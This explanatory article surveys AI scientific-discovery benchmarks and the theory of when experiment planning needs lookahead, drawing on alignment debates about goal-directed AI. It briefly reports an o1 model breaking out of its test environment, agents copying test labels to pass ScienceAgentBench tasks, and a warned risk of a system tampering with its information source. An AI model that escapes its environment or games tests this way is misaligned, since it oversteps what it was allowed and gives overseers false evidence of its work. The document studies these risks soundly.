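# Benchmarks of autonomous experimental discovery by AI agents, and whether they test the planning of experiments

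## Executing an analysis, choosing an experiment and planning several ahead

Benchmarks of autonomous experimental discovery measure how well AI agents do scientific work without step-by-step guidance. Some tasks give the agent a spreadsheet and a question about it, while others require it to find out why settlers in a simulated colony are falling ill. An agent can be very good at analysing data that somebody else collected and still be poor at deciding what to measure next, so a high score does not necessarily show that AI can do science, though people tend to read it that way. It therefore matters whether a benchmark requires an agent to plan a series of experiments or only to carry out an analysis whose form the task already sets.

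### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a programmer runs it in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to run some code, and other software, called the scaffold, executes the action and adds the result to the model's input before the next step. The scaffold also prompts the model and stores the history of the run. An elaborate scaffold may supply part of the method too. If the programmer writes a prompt telling the model to list three hypotheses, rank them and test the top one, the score measures the combined performance of the model and the scaffold.

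A benchmark adds tasks and a way to score them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines useful terms for this in its engineering guidance. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance. The transcript, or trace, is the full record of a run, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end, which can differ from what the agent claims. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. A grader that checks only the outcome gives the same score to an agent that found the answer with a well-chosen experiment, one that tried everything, one that guessed, and one that had seen the answer in its training data.

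Five benchmarks matter most here:

- ScienceAgentBench gives an agent a dataset and a task from a published study and asks for a program that does the analysis.
- BixBench supplies biological data and asks questions that take some analysis to answer.
- MLE-bench enters the agent in past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle.
- PaperBench asks the agent to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, writing the code from scratch.
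- DiscoveryWorld places the agent in a simulated world where it has to gather its own observations and work out an explanation.

### Five levels of demand

Suppose a microbiology laboratory has a bacterial strain that survives an antibiotic lethal to its relatives. The laboratory could ask an agent for five kinds of help, each more demanding than the last.

1. Carry out a stated analysis. The agent gets a file of growth measurements and instructions to fit a line to the logarithm of cell density between hours two and five, then report the doubling time for each strain.
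2. Choose the analysis for given data. The file is the same, but now the request is only to find out whether the drug slows the resistant strain. The agent has to decide which hours to use, what to do about contaminated samples and which statistical test fits.
3. Try variants and keep whichever scores best. The laboratory has genomes and survival records for 500 related strains and wants a program that predicts survival from the genome. The agent writes one, gets back an accuracy score, changes something and tries again.
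4. Choose the next experiment for what it will reveal. The strain may be pumping the drug out of its cells, or an enzyme may be breaking the drug down. Repeating the survival test is useless, since the strain survives either way. A chemical that blocks the pumps will kill the strain if pumps are responsible and leave it alive if an enzyme is, so that is the experiment to run.
5. Take a step that pays off only through later experiments. The agent recommends three weeks of engineering to make a version of the strain in which a chemical can switch off any one of 40 suspect genes. The engineering reveals nothing about the resistance. It pays because each gene then takes a day to test instead of a week, and testing all 40 takes about two months instead of nine.

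| Demand | Does it require choosing by predicted effects? | Does it take several steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out a stated analysis | No | Often, but the instructions set them |
| Choose the analysis | Very little; knowing the usual practice is mostly enough | Often |
| Try variants and keep the best | No, though good predictions save attempts | Yes, with a score after each |
| Choose the next experiment | Yes, the effects of that one experiment | No, though the agent can repeat the choice |
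| Prepare for later experiments | Yes, over the whole series | Yes, necessarily |

The length of a run is therefore a poor measure of how much the agent planned, because an agent can execute 300 commands without once considering what a different command would have revealed.

Trying variants is the level that people most easily mistake for experimental science. Each attempt does give the agent a new observation, its score, but the agent can choose attempts almost blindly and still improve by keeping whatever scores better. It is really experimenting when it picks a variant for what the result will reveal, for example when it deliberately removes a component it thinks is necessary, to measure how much the result worsens. An observer who sees only the final score can't tell the two apart. In a laboratory, there is no running score for how well an agent understands a mechanism, so an agent that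 depends on one will struggle there.

### Why people ask whether discovery needs planning

The question comes largely from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Some alignment writers hold that discovery, unlike prediction, needs consequentialist planning, which means choosing actions for their predicted effects. If they are right, a capable AI scientist would also be a capable planner, and they worry most about planners whose goals differ from ours.

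Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, made the case in a 2021 debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. An AI can prove theorems within a formal system, but to do science it must model the real world, form hypotheses about it and design experiments. Designing an experiment means searching possible set-ups for one whose results will differ depending on which hypothesis is true. This is a search over actions by their predicted results, and Yudkowsky argued that the same search will plan anything else if given a different goal. He thought a system might be less dangerous if it only studied observations it did not help produce, because it would lack an important part of this structure. The first two requests in the laboratory example fit this exception almost exactly.

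In a comment on *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), Ngo's summary of his own position, Yudkowsky argued that a system that writes plans but never acts on them can hardly differ much inside from an agent, because it becomes one as soon as somebody adds a switch that routes its outputs to a motor. He compared proposals for such systems to asking for a machine that drives red cars but not blue ones. A comment on *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment plans* quotes him raising the same worry by asking whether a system that solves science problems contains "a little goal-oriented mind" that works backwards from what it is trying to predict.

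Ngo answers in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that people once thought chess needed something like general intelligence, and then a program that could do nothing else beat them at it. The same happened with Go, StarCraft and protein folding, and Ngo expected the trend to continue through theorem-proving, programming and many types of scientific research. Yudkowsky could imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, without catastrophe, but he couldn't imagine the same of an AI designing molecular machinery. Such a proof by an AI would therefore be consistent with both men's views and wouldn't show which was right.

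Game-playing programs are better evidence for Ngo than protein folding is. Protein-structure predictors learned from decades of measurements that human scientists had chosen and made, so what they do is far from planning experiments. Chess and Go programs do look many moves ahead but can't do anything outside the game, which shows that planning can be narrow. However, their programmers could write down the rules of the game, while an experimenter is still trying to find out how the system under study works.

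Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a different argument, which is more about the advantages of agents than about whether they are necessary. It responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, as a tool that computes which action would score best and displays it for a person to consider. An agent computes the same thing and then does it. Gwern replies that agents will win out because they learn better as well as act faster. They can choose which data to learn from, and some data are far more valuable than others. On one toy problem, a learner that picks its own examples needs on the order of log(1/ε) labelled examples to bring the error down to ε, instead of on the order of 1/ε. Ignoring constants, it reaches an error of one in a thousand with about ten examples instead of a thousand. Clinical trials that check their results as they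 go can likewise stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would use.

This is a strong argument for letting results guide the choice of the next observation, but a much weaker one for looking further ahead. The standard example of the logarithmic saving is finding a cut-off point on a line, where the learner repeatedly asks about the middle of the remaining interval and never considers more than one question at a time. The saving is also the same no matter who carries out the experiment. Gwern argues separately that people slow things down. If a human check takes half the time of each decision, improving the software can at most double the speed. This limit matters a great deal for experiments that run on a computer in seconds, but in a laboratory where the bacteria need two days to grow, a ten-minute check by a scientist adds very little to the total time.

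*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, extends the argument from experiments to training in general, claiming that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The model showed initiative in pursuing an assigned task, but the example doesn't show whether scientific tasks in particular elicit such initiative.

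### Proposing experiments without a goal-directed agent

The most developed opposing view is that science needs experiments but choosing them does not require an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains data and answers questions with probabilities but pursues no goals. They define an agent as having intelligence, some means of acting on the world, and goal-directedness, which is a preference for one state of the world over another when all else is equal. All three come in degrees. This definition is more demanding than one that counts any language model run in a loop as an agent. On their account, a model that has only learned to predict human text has no such preference, though a scaffold that writes goals into its input can put it to goal-directed use.

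To choose experiments, their system holds many theories at once, weighted by how simple they are and how well they fit the data. For a candidate experiment, it draws a theory according to the weights, draws a result that the theory predicts, and computes how much more likely that result is under the theory than under the weighted average of all the theories. If pumps and the enzyme are equally likely explanations, the death of the bacteria after the pump-blocker has probability 1 if pumps are responsible and 1/2 overall. The ratio is 2, which is one bit of information. Repeating the survival test gives a ratio of 1 and no information. A neural network learns from many such draws to estimate the average information each experiment would give, and a second network proposes experiments, favouring those with high estimates. People carry them out, the results change the weights, and the cycle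 repeats.

By Yudkowsky's standard this still counts as choosing actions for their consequences, but the consequences are changes in the system's knowledge, and it has no preference between living and dead bacteria. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between such a system and a dangerous agent is narrow. They warn that a system that proposes experiments might raise its information gain by tampering with the source of the information, so designers have to rule such experiments out. Asking it for plans of action could also bring back the familiar dangers. Feeding its own outputs and new observations into the next query would turn it into an agent, which is close to what Yudkowsky said about the switch. They disagree with him about whether designers can prevent these outcomes.

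Two things limit how far the proposal answers the original claim. It was a research plan in 2025, and the inference methods behind it had so far handled only theories short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models. More importantly, the procedure values each experiment by what that experiment will reveal, so it would assign no value to the three weeks of engineering in the laboratory example. Someone could extend the calculation to whole series of experiments, but then the system would be planning ahead, though only to gain knowledge.

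Later work on the Scientist AI separates the component that acts from the one that predicts. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a scaffold that proposes an action, such as deploying a software patch, a predictor that forecasts what will happen, and another layer that compares the forecast with preset safety limits. The safety arguments in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) cover only the predictor and leave safety cases for agentic scaffolds to future work. If discovery requires planning several experiments ahead, that planning may well happen in the scaffold, which the arguments don't yet cover.

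### What each side should expect a good benchmark to show

Yudkowsky and Ngo debated in 2021, before any of the five benchmarks existed, so neither made forecasts about them, but their positions imply some. If Yudkowsky is right, agents that can't plan should stop improving at some point on tasks that truly require discovery, and agents that get past that point should also get better at planning in unrelated fields. On Ngo's view, narrow training could produce high scores with little of that transfer. Gwern would expect an agent that picks and runs its own experiments to beat any system that only advises, by a margin that grows as the tasks get harder.

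Bengio and colleagues' view suggests comparing a full agent with a predictor that only ranks experiments, leaving a person or a simple script to run the top-ranked one. Both would have the same budget. If the predictor does as well as the agent, then choosing experiments well doesn't require a goal-directed agent. The comparison should look for a difference on tasks that involve something like the engineered strain, where the best first step reveals nothing by itself.

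A clear win for the planner would show that planning within the task helps discovery, but not that the system has goals outside the task. None of these comparisons can be made on a task that supplies the data and the question, because every side of the argument expects a capable system to do well there.

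## When finding something out requires looking several experiments ahead

An experimenter who always runs the most revealing next experiment often makes the same choices as one who plans several experiments ahead. When the choices match, a test can't distinguish level 4 of the laboratory example (choosing the next experiment for what it will reveal) from level 5 (taking a step whose benefit comes only through later experiments). Statisticians and computer scientists have proved a good deal about when the two lead to different actions.

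### What an experiment is expected to reveal

The statistician Lindley proposed scoring an experiment by the information it provides in a 1956 paper in *The Annals of Mathematical Statistics*. Lindley had in mind experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", and borrowed a measure of uncertainty, called entropy, from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If θ stands for what the experimenter wants to know and p(θ) for the probability of each possible answer, the entropy in bits is

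H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ), summed over the possible answers.

The uncertainty is 3 bits when there are eight equally likely answers, because finding the right one takes three yes-or-no questions that each halve the list. It is 0 bits when the answer is certain.

The expected information gain (EIG) of an experiment is the average amount by which it will reduce this entropy. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, give a general definition. When an experiment has a finite number of possible results, it comes to

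EIG(x) = H(θ) − Σ p(y | x) H(θ | y, x), summed over the possible results.

Here x is the experiment and y is a possible result. The term p(y | x) is the probability assigned to that result before running the experiment, and H(θ | y, x) is the entropy that would remain after seeing it. For the pump-blocking experiment, the formula gives the same 1 bit as Bengio and colleagues' procedure.

EIG also measures how much better the experimenter could predict the result if they already knew the answer. A coin toss is unpredictable, but knowing how the bacteria resist the drug wouldn't help predict it, so its EIG is zero.

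A myopic, or greedy, experimenter computes the EIG of every available experiment under its current beliefs and runs the one with the highest EIG, or the highest EIG per unit of cost if costs differ. It then updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and repeats the process. It adapts to every result but never looks more than one experiment ahead. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), who train language models on EIG in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, point out that this is a weakness because an experimenter sometimes has to start with an experiment that reveals little in order to learn more later.

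### When the greedy choice is nearly the best

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, found conditions under which this weakness costs little. Take any measure of progress, such as the share of hypotheses eliminated so far. One condition is that no further test ever has a negative expected benefit. The other is that the expected benefit of a given test never grows as results come in:

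Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′)

Here Δ(e | ψ) is the expected benefit of test e given the results ψ, and ψ′ contains the same results and possibly more. Golovin and Krause call this property adaptive submodularity. It is a form of diminishing returns for someone who chooses each test after seeing the results of earlier ones.

If both conditions hold, a greedy experimenter with k tests makes on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the progress that the best possible strategy makes with k tests. At any point, the best strategy's k tests would be enough to close the gap between the greedy experimenter's progress and the best strategy's total, so on average each would close at least 1/k of it. A test is never worth more later than it is now, so some test available now must close at least that much, and the greedy experimenter picks one at least as good. After k such steps, less than 1/e of the original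 gap is left. With twice as many tests as the best strategy, the guarantee rises to about 86%. These are worst-case figures, and greedy choice often does better.

Suppose a doctor is diagnosing a patient with error-free tests, each of which rules out some of the possible illnesses. Golovin and Krause prove that the total probability of the eliminated illnesses satisfies both conditions, so the benefit of looking ahead is limited. For fitting a regression model, *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which greedily chosen data are nearly as good as fully planned data.

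The conditions fail when results are informative only in combination. Suppose a strain will survive a new drug only if exactly one of two genes is active, and each gene is active with probability 1/2. Testing either gene alone leaves survival at even odds, so each test has an EIG of zero, but testing both shows whether the strain will survive. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) uses an example of this form to prove that information gain does not always have diminishing returns. Returns do diminish when the tests are chosen in advance and their results are independent of one another given the value of the unknown. *Learning-To-Measure* (2025) gives a medical example, in which a chest X-ray becomes informative only once the doctor has seen an electrocardiogram.

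A greedy experimenter facing such a problem may have no basis for choosing its first experiment. In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026), an agent has to work out which of several hidden rules governs an environment. In all four test environments, the EIG of every first action is exactly zero. Searching all sufficiently long action sequences succeeded in all four, and greedy choice succeeded in two. In a maze whose layout rotates, greedy choice either succeeded or failed completely depending on the order in which the program happened to list the actions.

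Errors in the tests can also mislead a greedy experimenter. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) shows that greedily maximising information gain can perform poorly when observations are noisy. It proposes a different one-step score, which favours tests that separate pairs of hypotheses calling for different decisions. Choosing greedily by this score provably requires not many more tests than the best strategy. So a greedy agent may do badly because it scores its options badly, and not because the problem requires lookahead.

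Golovin and Krause's guarantee also assumes that the list of tests is fixed and that the experimenter can run any of them from the beginning. In a laboratory, much of the work goes into making new tests possible.

### Eight mechanisms and one instrument

A small example shows what happens without that assumption. A strain resists a drug through one of eight equally likely mechanisms, so the uncertainty is 3 bits, and the agent has a budget of 4 units. A probe uses 1 unit and tests whether one chosen mechanism is the right one. Building an instrument uses 2 units and reveals nothing about the mechanism, but a single reading from it then uses 1 unit and identifies the mechanism. At the end the agent names a mechanism, guessing if it has to.

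With probability 1/8 the first probe gets a yes, which leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise seven mechanisms remain, with an entropy of log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. The EIG of the probe is therefore

3 − (7/8 × 2.81) ≈ 0.54 bits.

Building has an EIG of 0. The greedy agent probes, and if the answer is no it faces the same kind of choice again, with a probe still worth something and building still worth nothing. It never builds. Its four probes find the mechanism with probability 4/8. In the remaining cases four mechanisms are left and a guess is right one time in four, which brings the total to

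4/8 + (4/8 × 1/4) = 5/8.

The planner builds the instrument, takes the reading and identifies the right mechanism every time, using 3 units. The greedy agent uses more, 3.25 units on average, even though it stops early when a probe succeeds.

The agent can still recover after one failed probe, because its remaining 3 units are exactly enough to build the instrument and take a reading. After a second probe, it could still build the instrument but would not have enough units left to use it.

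No other way of using four probes does better than choosing them greedily, so greedy probing is not the problem here. The guarantee for greedy choice applies to the probes if progress is measured by the probability of the mechanisms eliminated, but not if it is measured in bits. By the first measure, a probe's expected benefit falls from 0.219 to 0.214 and then to 0.208, as the theorem requires. In bits, it rises from 0.59 after one "no" to 0.72 after three, because the list is getting shorter. The reading does not have diminishing returns on any measure, because it has no value until the instrument exists and then gives the full answer.

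### Longer chains of preparation

An agent that considers pairs of actions would solve the eight-mechanism problem, since building and reading together yield 3 bits of information for 3 units. But Hassoon and Dredze prove in *Capability-Gated Planning* (August 2026) that no fixed amount of lookahead is enough in general.

In this problem, the unknown is a single yes-or-no fact with even odds. The agent has to reach a set level of confidence about it using as few units of resources as it can. It has two kinds of probe, each of which uses 1 unit. A direct probe is right with probability (1 + γ)/2, where γ is small, so it is only slightly better than a coin toss. A precise probe is always right, but it becomes available only after d + 1 building steps, which must be done in order and reveal nothing about the unknown.

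The theorem covers every agent that scores an action only by its cost and by what it could observe within the next d steps, and that always prefers some information to none. Such an agent gives the first building step the same score as an equally costly action that reveals nothing, because it could not use the precise probe within d steps. It therefore takes a direct probe, which brings the precise probe no closer, so it makes the same choice next time and never starts building.

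The planner uses at most (d + 1)c + 1 units, where c is the number of units each building step takes. An agent that uses only direct probes needs on the order of log(1/ε)/γ² of them to reach confidence 1 − ε. To reach 95% confidence, it needs about 3,300 probes on average if the probe is right 51% of the time, and about 330,000 if the probe is right 50.1% of the time. With two building steps at 3 units each, the planner needs 7 units in both cases. Hassoon and Dredze conclude that for any horizon d and any factor, there is a problem on which an agent with that horizon does worse than the planner by that factor. An agent with a horizon of d + 2 would solve this problem, but it would fail in the same way on a problem with a longer chain.

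The proof relies on some strong assumptions. Building must reveal nothing about the question. Scientists often learn something while making a real instrument, and the theorem doesn't cover steps that both build an instrument and provide evidence. Building must also take fewer resources than probing until the answer is clear, and the precise probe must make no errors. The question and the hypotheses stay fixed, so the theorem doesn't cover instruments that lead scientists to hypotheses nobody had thought of.

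The theorem also applies only to agents that score actions in the way described. Hassoon and Dredze note that a language model need not judge actions this way. A model trained on thousands of papers in which people built instruments may favour building one without calculating anything about later readings. They write that whether models do favour such steps is an empirical question.

Hassoon and Dredze's simulation uses a hidden logic circuit. Observing the circuit's outputs uses little of the agent's budget, but the question concerns a node deep inside that affects the outputs only faintly. To measure that node, the agent must build two tools in order, each using 3 units of a 30-unit budget. Across 100 generated worlds, greedy choice by EIG per unit of budget never reached the required confidence and used the whole budget on probes. Their planner reached it in all 100 worlds and gave the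 right answer every time. It built exactly two tools and made about three probes, using 9.2 units on average.

The planner, CG-Plan, works backwards from the question instead of searching through long sequences of actions. It finds the set of tools that would make the relevant measurement possible using the least budget, then adds an estimate of how many measurements it would need with them. It compares the total with the budget needed to probe directly and chooses the option that uses less. With either part of the estimate removed, it failed in all 20 worlds. It never built anything when the budget for tools was left out, and when the measurement estimate was left out, it built both tools and then wasted the rest of the budget on uninformative probes.

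In other runs, Hassoon and Dredze made the deep node progressively easier to detect from the outputs. Greedy choice went from never succeeding to always succeeding over a narrow range, and where detection was easiest, it also used fewer resources than CG-Plan. In a separate test, an agent with a fixed horizon succeeded only when its horizon was longer than the chain of tools, as the theorem predicts. Adding random actions to a short-sighted agent helped only when direct probing could still settle the question, and even then the agent used 11 to 19 times as many resources as CG-Plan.

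UCT, a general-purpose method that samples possible futures, solved the standard version with 300 simulated futures per decision, and needed 3,000 when the chain had five tools. So the problem does not require a planner designed for it. However, Hassoon and Dredze gave both UCT and CG-Plan a complete map of which tools enable which measurements, which a scientist usually has to find out as well.

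The simulation confirms the mechanism behind the theorem but is weak evidence about science, because Hassoon and Dredze designed the worlds to have this structure. They acknowledge this, and also that the proof is simple once the type of agent is defined. They suggest checking how often known discoveries in the history of science depended on a chain of preparation that a short-sighted experimenter would not have started.

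### Replacing lookahead with a better score

In *Depth or Description?* (November 2026), Sengupta reaches a partly opposing conclusion, that an agent that seems to need lookahead may only need a better description of what it is trying to learn.

Suppose the laboratory's records on the strain are in one of five notebooks, and an index card lists which one. Reading the card is the right first step, but an agent that scores actions only by what they reveal about the mechanism would give it zero, because the card contains nothing about the mechanism. The agent could recognize the card's value by looking two steps ahead. It could also do so by including the location of the records in what it is trying to find out, since reading the card would then be informative immediately.

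Sengupta proves a general version. Suppose a hidden cause settles the answer, and the results of different questions are independent once the cause is known. Then any useful series of questions must include at least one that reveals something about the cause by itself. A score based on the hidden cause will therefore rate at least one question above zero whenever a useful series exists, even when a score based on the final answer rates every question at zero.

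The score can still rank the wrong question highest. In Sengupta's example, the agent must determine whether two random bits differ, and it may ask two questions. If the hidden cause consists of the two bits, asking about either one scores 1 bit, so the agent asks about both and gets the answer. If the agent can also ask an irrelevant question with four equally likely answers, and the description of the cause includes its answer, that question scores 2 bits. A rule that always asks the highest-scoring question then starts with it and can no longer learn both relevant bits. Looking two steps ahead gives the same value under either description, because it counts only what the answers contribute to the final decision.

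In experiments, the score did well when the description of the hidden cause was good. On one synthetic benchmark designed so that short-sighted questioning does badly, it reached 95.9% accuracy with seven questions, against 88.5% for a three-step lookahead, and used about 1/6,600 of the computation. For a noisier version where each question carried a penalty, Sengupta added a rule for when to stop and a simulation of what would follow each possible first question. The result was within 0.0031 points of three-step lookahead, where a correct answer earns 1 point, and took about a twelfth of the search. On another synthetic task, the score failed when the hidden cause was described by the full list of features, but it matched a full search when used with a compact description and the stopping rule.

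The improved versions look ahead by simulating what will happen until the budget runs out. They follow only one line of questions, so this planning takes little compute. The results on ordinary data are better evidence that lookahead is often unnecessary. Across nine real datasets, looking three questions ahead instead of two gained 0.01 points on average, with an interval from −0.0125 to 0.0324, and most of the gain came from two datasets. In these tasks, the agent chose up to three features of a case to look at, which is closer to diagnosis than to a research programme.

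In Sengupta's problems the agent can ask every question from the start, which is why the method doesn't help with the eight mechanisms. The index card contains information, and a suitable description of the unknown gives that information a value. Building the instrument has the same outcome whichever mechanism is at work, so it reveals nothing about the mechanism, however the mechanism is described. If the building might fail, its outcome would have some information value, but only about the equipment.

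An agent can still choose well using a different kind of one-step score. CG-Plan itself picks its next action by adding the action's cost to an estimate of the cost that would remain afterwards. It needs no deep search because the estimate already includes the value of tools. An agent can therefore take the right preparatory step without searching several steps ahead, if its designers or its training have given it a good enough estimate of what preparation is worth. Taking that step shows that the agent acted with foresight, but not how it chose the step.

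### What makes the greedy agent and the planner diverge

Changing one detail of the eight-mechanism example at a time shows how much the details matter. The percentages are the chances of naming the right mechanism.

| Version | Greedy agent | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with 4 units | 62.5%, spending 3.25 on average | 100%, spending 3 |
| 7 units to spend | 100%, spending 4.4 on average | 100%, spending 3 |
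| 2 units to spend | 37.5%, spending 1.9 on average | 37.5%, spending 1.9 on average |
| Instrument already built | 100%, spending 1 | 100%, spending 1 |
| Probes can ask about any group of mechanisms | 100%, spending 3 | 100%, spending 3 |
| 1,000 mechanisms instead of 8 | 0.5%, spending 4 | 100%, spending 3 |

The most important feature of these problems is an action, such as building an instrument, that reveals almost nothing but makes later experiments possible or greatly reduces the resources they need. If the instrument is already there, the greedy agent takes the reading at once. Searching without the instrument must also work poorly. If a probe can test whether the mechanism is among the first four, the greedy agent halves the list each time and uses no more resources than the planner. With 1,000 mechanisms and the original probes, the greedy agent has almost no chance of finding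 the right one.

The planner succeeds more often than the greedy agent only when the budget falls within a certain range. Two units are too few to build and use the instrument, so the planner does no better. Seven are enough to probe until the answer is certain, so the agents differ only in how many units they use. A benchmark that reports success rates and allows generous budgets would miss that difference. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a practical design method. The versions that looked ahead had lower errors when budgets were tight, but the myopic version caught up when budgets were large, because the limit then affected only the last few steps.

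The preparatory step must not be attractive for some other reason. If building the instrument revealed more than about 1.1 bits, its immediate value per unit would exceed that of a probe, and the greedy agent would build it without considering the reading. A language model might also build the only instrument available out of habit, because that is what scientists in its training data do. The task is harder to pass by habit when it offers several plausible instruments and only one allows the decisive measurement, because the agent then has to work out which one to build.

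## Benchmarks that supply the data and check the answer: ScienceAgentBench and BixBench

ScienceAgentBench and BixBench give the agent files from experiments that other people ran, together with a task or a question. Because the evidence it needs already exists, the agent can't choose between probing and building an instrument. Scientists spend a great deal of time on this kind of work, so the benchmarks measure something useful. Newer benchmarks of the same type include analyses that take many hours, in which one bad decision spoils every later step. An analysis that long may require planning even though it contains no experiments.

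### ScienceAgentBench: one program per task

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *ScienceAgentBench* to test whether agents could do individual parts of a scientist's work before anyone claimed that they could do all of it. Nine graduate students looked for peer-reviewed papers with publicly released code and data in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geographical information science, and psychology and cognitive neuroscience. They turned self-contained pieces of the code into 110 tasks, and nine subject experts checked whether the tasks were realistic. After several rounds of review, 102 tasks from 44 papers remained.

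For each task, the agent gets a short instruction and a description of the dataset. It may also get up to three pieces of advice from an expert, such as a formula or an example of how to use a software package. It must return a single Python program that runs on its own. The reference programs, which the agent doesn't see, average about 59 lines.

In one task, the agent must use ClinTox, a drug dataset, to train a single model that predicts both whether a drug is toxic and whether the US Food and Drug Administration approved it, then save the predictions for a set of test drugs. The expert advice describes the dataset and recommends a way to turn each molecule into a list of numbers that records its chemical substructures. The agent's program might load the data, convert the molecules, fit a neural network and save the predictions. The grader runs the program and computes a score called ROC-AUC,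 which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and the program needs at least 0.77 to pass.

So the agent chooses a model and a way to train it, but it doesn't choose what to find out about the drugs. The other tasks have the same form. In one, the agent uses motion sensor data to work out when a person fell asleep and woke up, and its times must match the reference answer. In another, it maps gaps in the coverage of Toronto's fire stations. GPT-4o scores the map against a reference map, and a score of 60 passes.

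In early trials, some agents opened the test file and copied the correct labels instead of training a model. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced those labels with dummy values. Where they could, they also removed five data points from each test set so that a program that loads the public version of the data from memory produces output of the wrong length and fails.

The first scores, from 2024, were low. With three attempts at each task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.4% of them using a scaffold called self-debug, in which the model runs its program, reads the errors and revises it. It solved only about 17% when it had to write the program in one go. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, reached 42.2% with self-debug. Running the code helped a lot, but the agent can learn only about its program from an error message, not about the subject it is studying, such as drugs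 or sleep.

The expert advice made little difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score with self-debug rose from 32.4% to 34.3%, and o1-preview's fell from 42.2% to 41.2%. Most agents solved somewhat more tasks with the advice, but their programs also crashed more often, because the experts recommended specialised packages and the agents called functions that didn't exist or used real ones incorrectly. Without the advice, the agents used familiar tools and sometimes wrote programs that ran without errors but produced an empty figure. Chen and colleagues also found that most of the failed programs written in one go had the right overall structure but got the details wrong. In 2024, then, agents had much more difficulty writing working code than deciding what the code should do.

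More recent scores come from a project at Princeton that runs many agents on the same tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covers 19 evaluations of 12 models on ScienceAgentBench. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 33.3% using the self-debug scaffold, but it scored only 9.8% with a general-purpose scaffold. The project's *ScienceAgentBench* page lists GPT-5 at 30.4% and no model released after August 2025. According to a note on its *SciCode Leaderboard* page, the project has paused adding new models. These scores are too old to show what current agents can do. They also aren't directly comparable with the 2024 scores, because the leaderboard counts one run per agent and Chen and colleagues counted the best of three.

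An agent can also fail because the task itself is defective. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, had language models cross-check each task's instruction, reference solution and grading script. They found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, and its makers confirmed all of them. One instruction names a file of heart recordings, but the reference solution reads a different file. Another asks for a list of drugs in a chemical notation, but the grading script looks for the ordinary name "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instruction exactly will fail.

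### BixBench: questions about a finished analysis

BixBench is a benchmark for bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. *Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025) describes how the research organisation FutureHouse built it from 53 "capsules". Each capsule holds a research question or hypothesis, the data, an expert's analysis code, and a short summary of the result. A language model drafted questions about each finished analysis from its code, and human analysts approved, edited or rejected them. This left 296 questions, three to eight per capsule.

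Because the questions come from finished analyses, they often specify the quantity that the original analyst computed. For one question, the agent must compute the correlation between gene length and average expression (how actively a cell uses a gene) among protein-coding genes. The agent doesn't have to think of gene length as a possible influence or decide that a correlation is the right test.

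In the open-answer mode, the agent writes its answer and a grader compares it with the reference. In March 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 17% right and GPT-4o got 9%. FutureHouse also ran a multiple-choice mode. When the options included "insufficient information", both models chose it so often that they did worse than random guessing. Without that option, they did slightly better than random, and about as well as models that answered from recall without any analysis. The analyses therefore contributed almost nothing to the multiple-choice scores.

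Multiple-choice scores from different groups are also not always comparable. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) explains that in the original procedure, a second model picks the option after reading the agent's answer and its analysis notebook. The system it describes uses a simpler version in which the second model isn't given the notebook.

By February 2026, scores on the full benchmark had risen to about 50%. Phylo, the company that makes the agent Biomni Lab, thought this was still too low, because users were finding the agents helpful. Its *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) sorted the answers marked wrong into three groups. Some came from real gaps in the agents' knowledge, such as confusing genes whose activity had risen with genes whose activity had fallen. Others came from ambiguous questions, such as one that left unclear whether "benign" genetic variants included those labelled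 "likely benign". In the rest, the reference answer was wrong, for example because the analyst had applied a statistical method meant for raw counts to normalised data.

Phylo then put together BixBench-Verified-50. It took a sample of questions, threw out some of the bad ones, and reworded or corrected others with the help of domain experts. The same agents did far better on it:

| Agent | Full BixBench | BixBench-Verified-50 |
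|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 65.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.2 | 38.5% | 61.3% |

Not all of this increase comes from fixing mistakes. Phylo revised 17 of the 50 questions, according to Tu and colleagues. The other 33 are original questions that passed the review, and questions with clear answers may also be easier.

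Some of the mistaken questions didn't mention a step that the reference program took. In the question about gene length, the program first dropped some genes according to their total expression. In another, it adjusted for the patients' sex, and in a third, it left out two samples. All five of the models that Tu and colleagues used as auditors noticed the missing samples, but Phylo's experts had not. An agent that got one of these questions wrong may have made a reasonable choice that differed from the analyst's. Better planning wouldn't have helped, because the data don't show what the analyst did.

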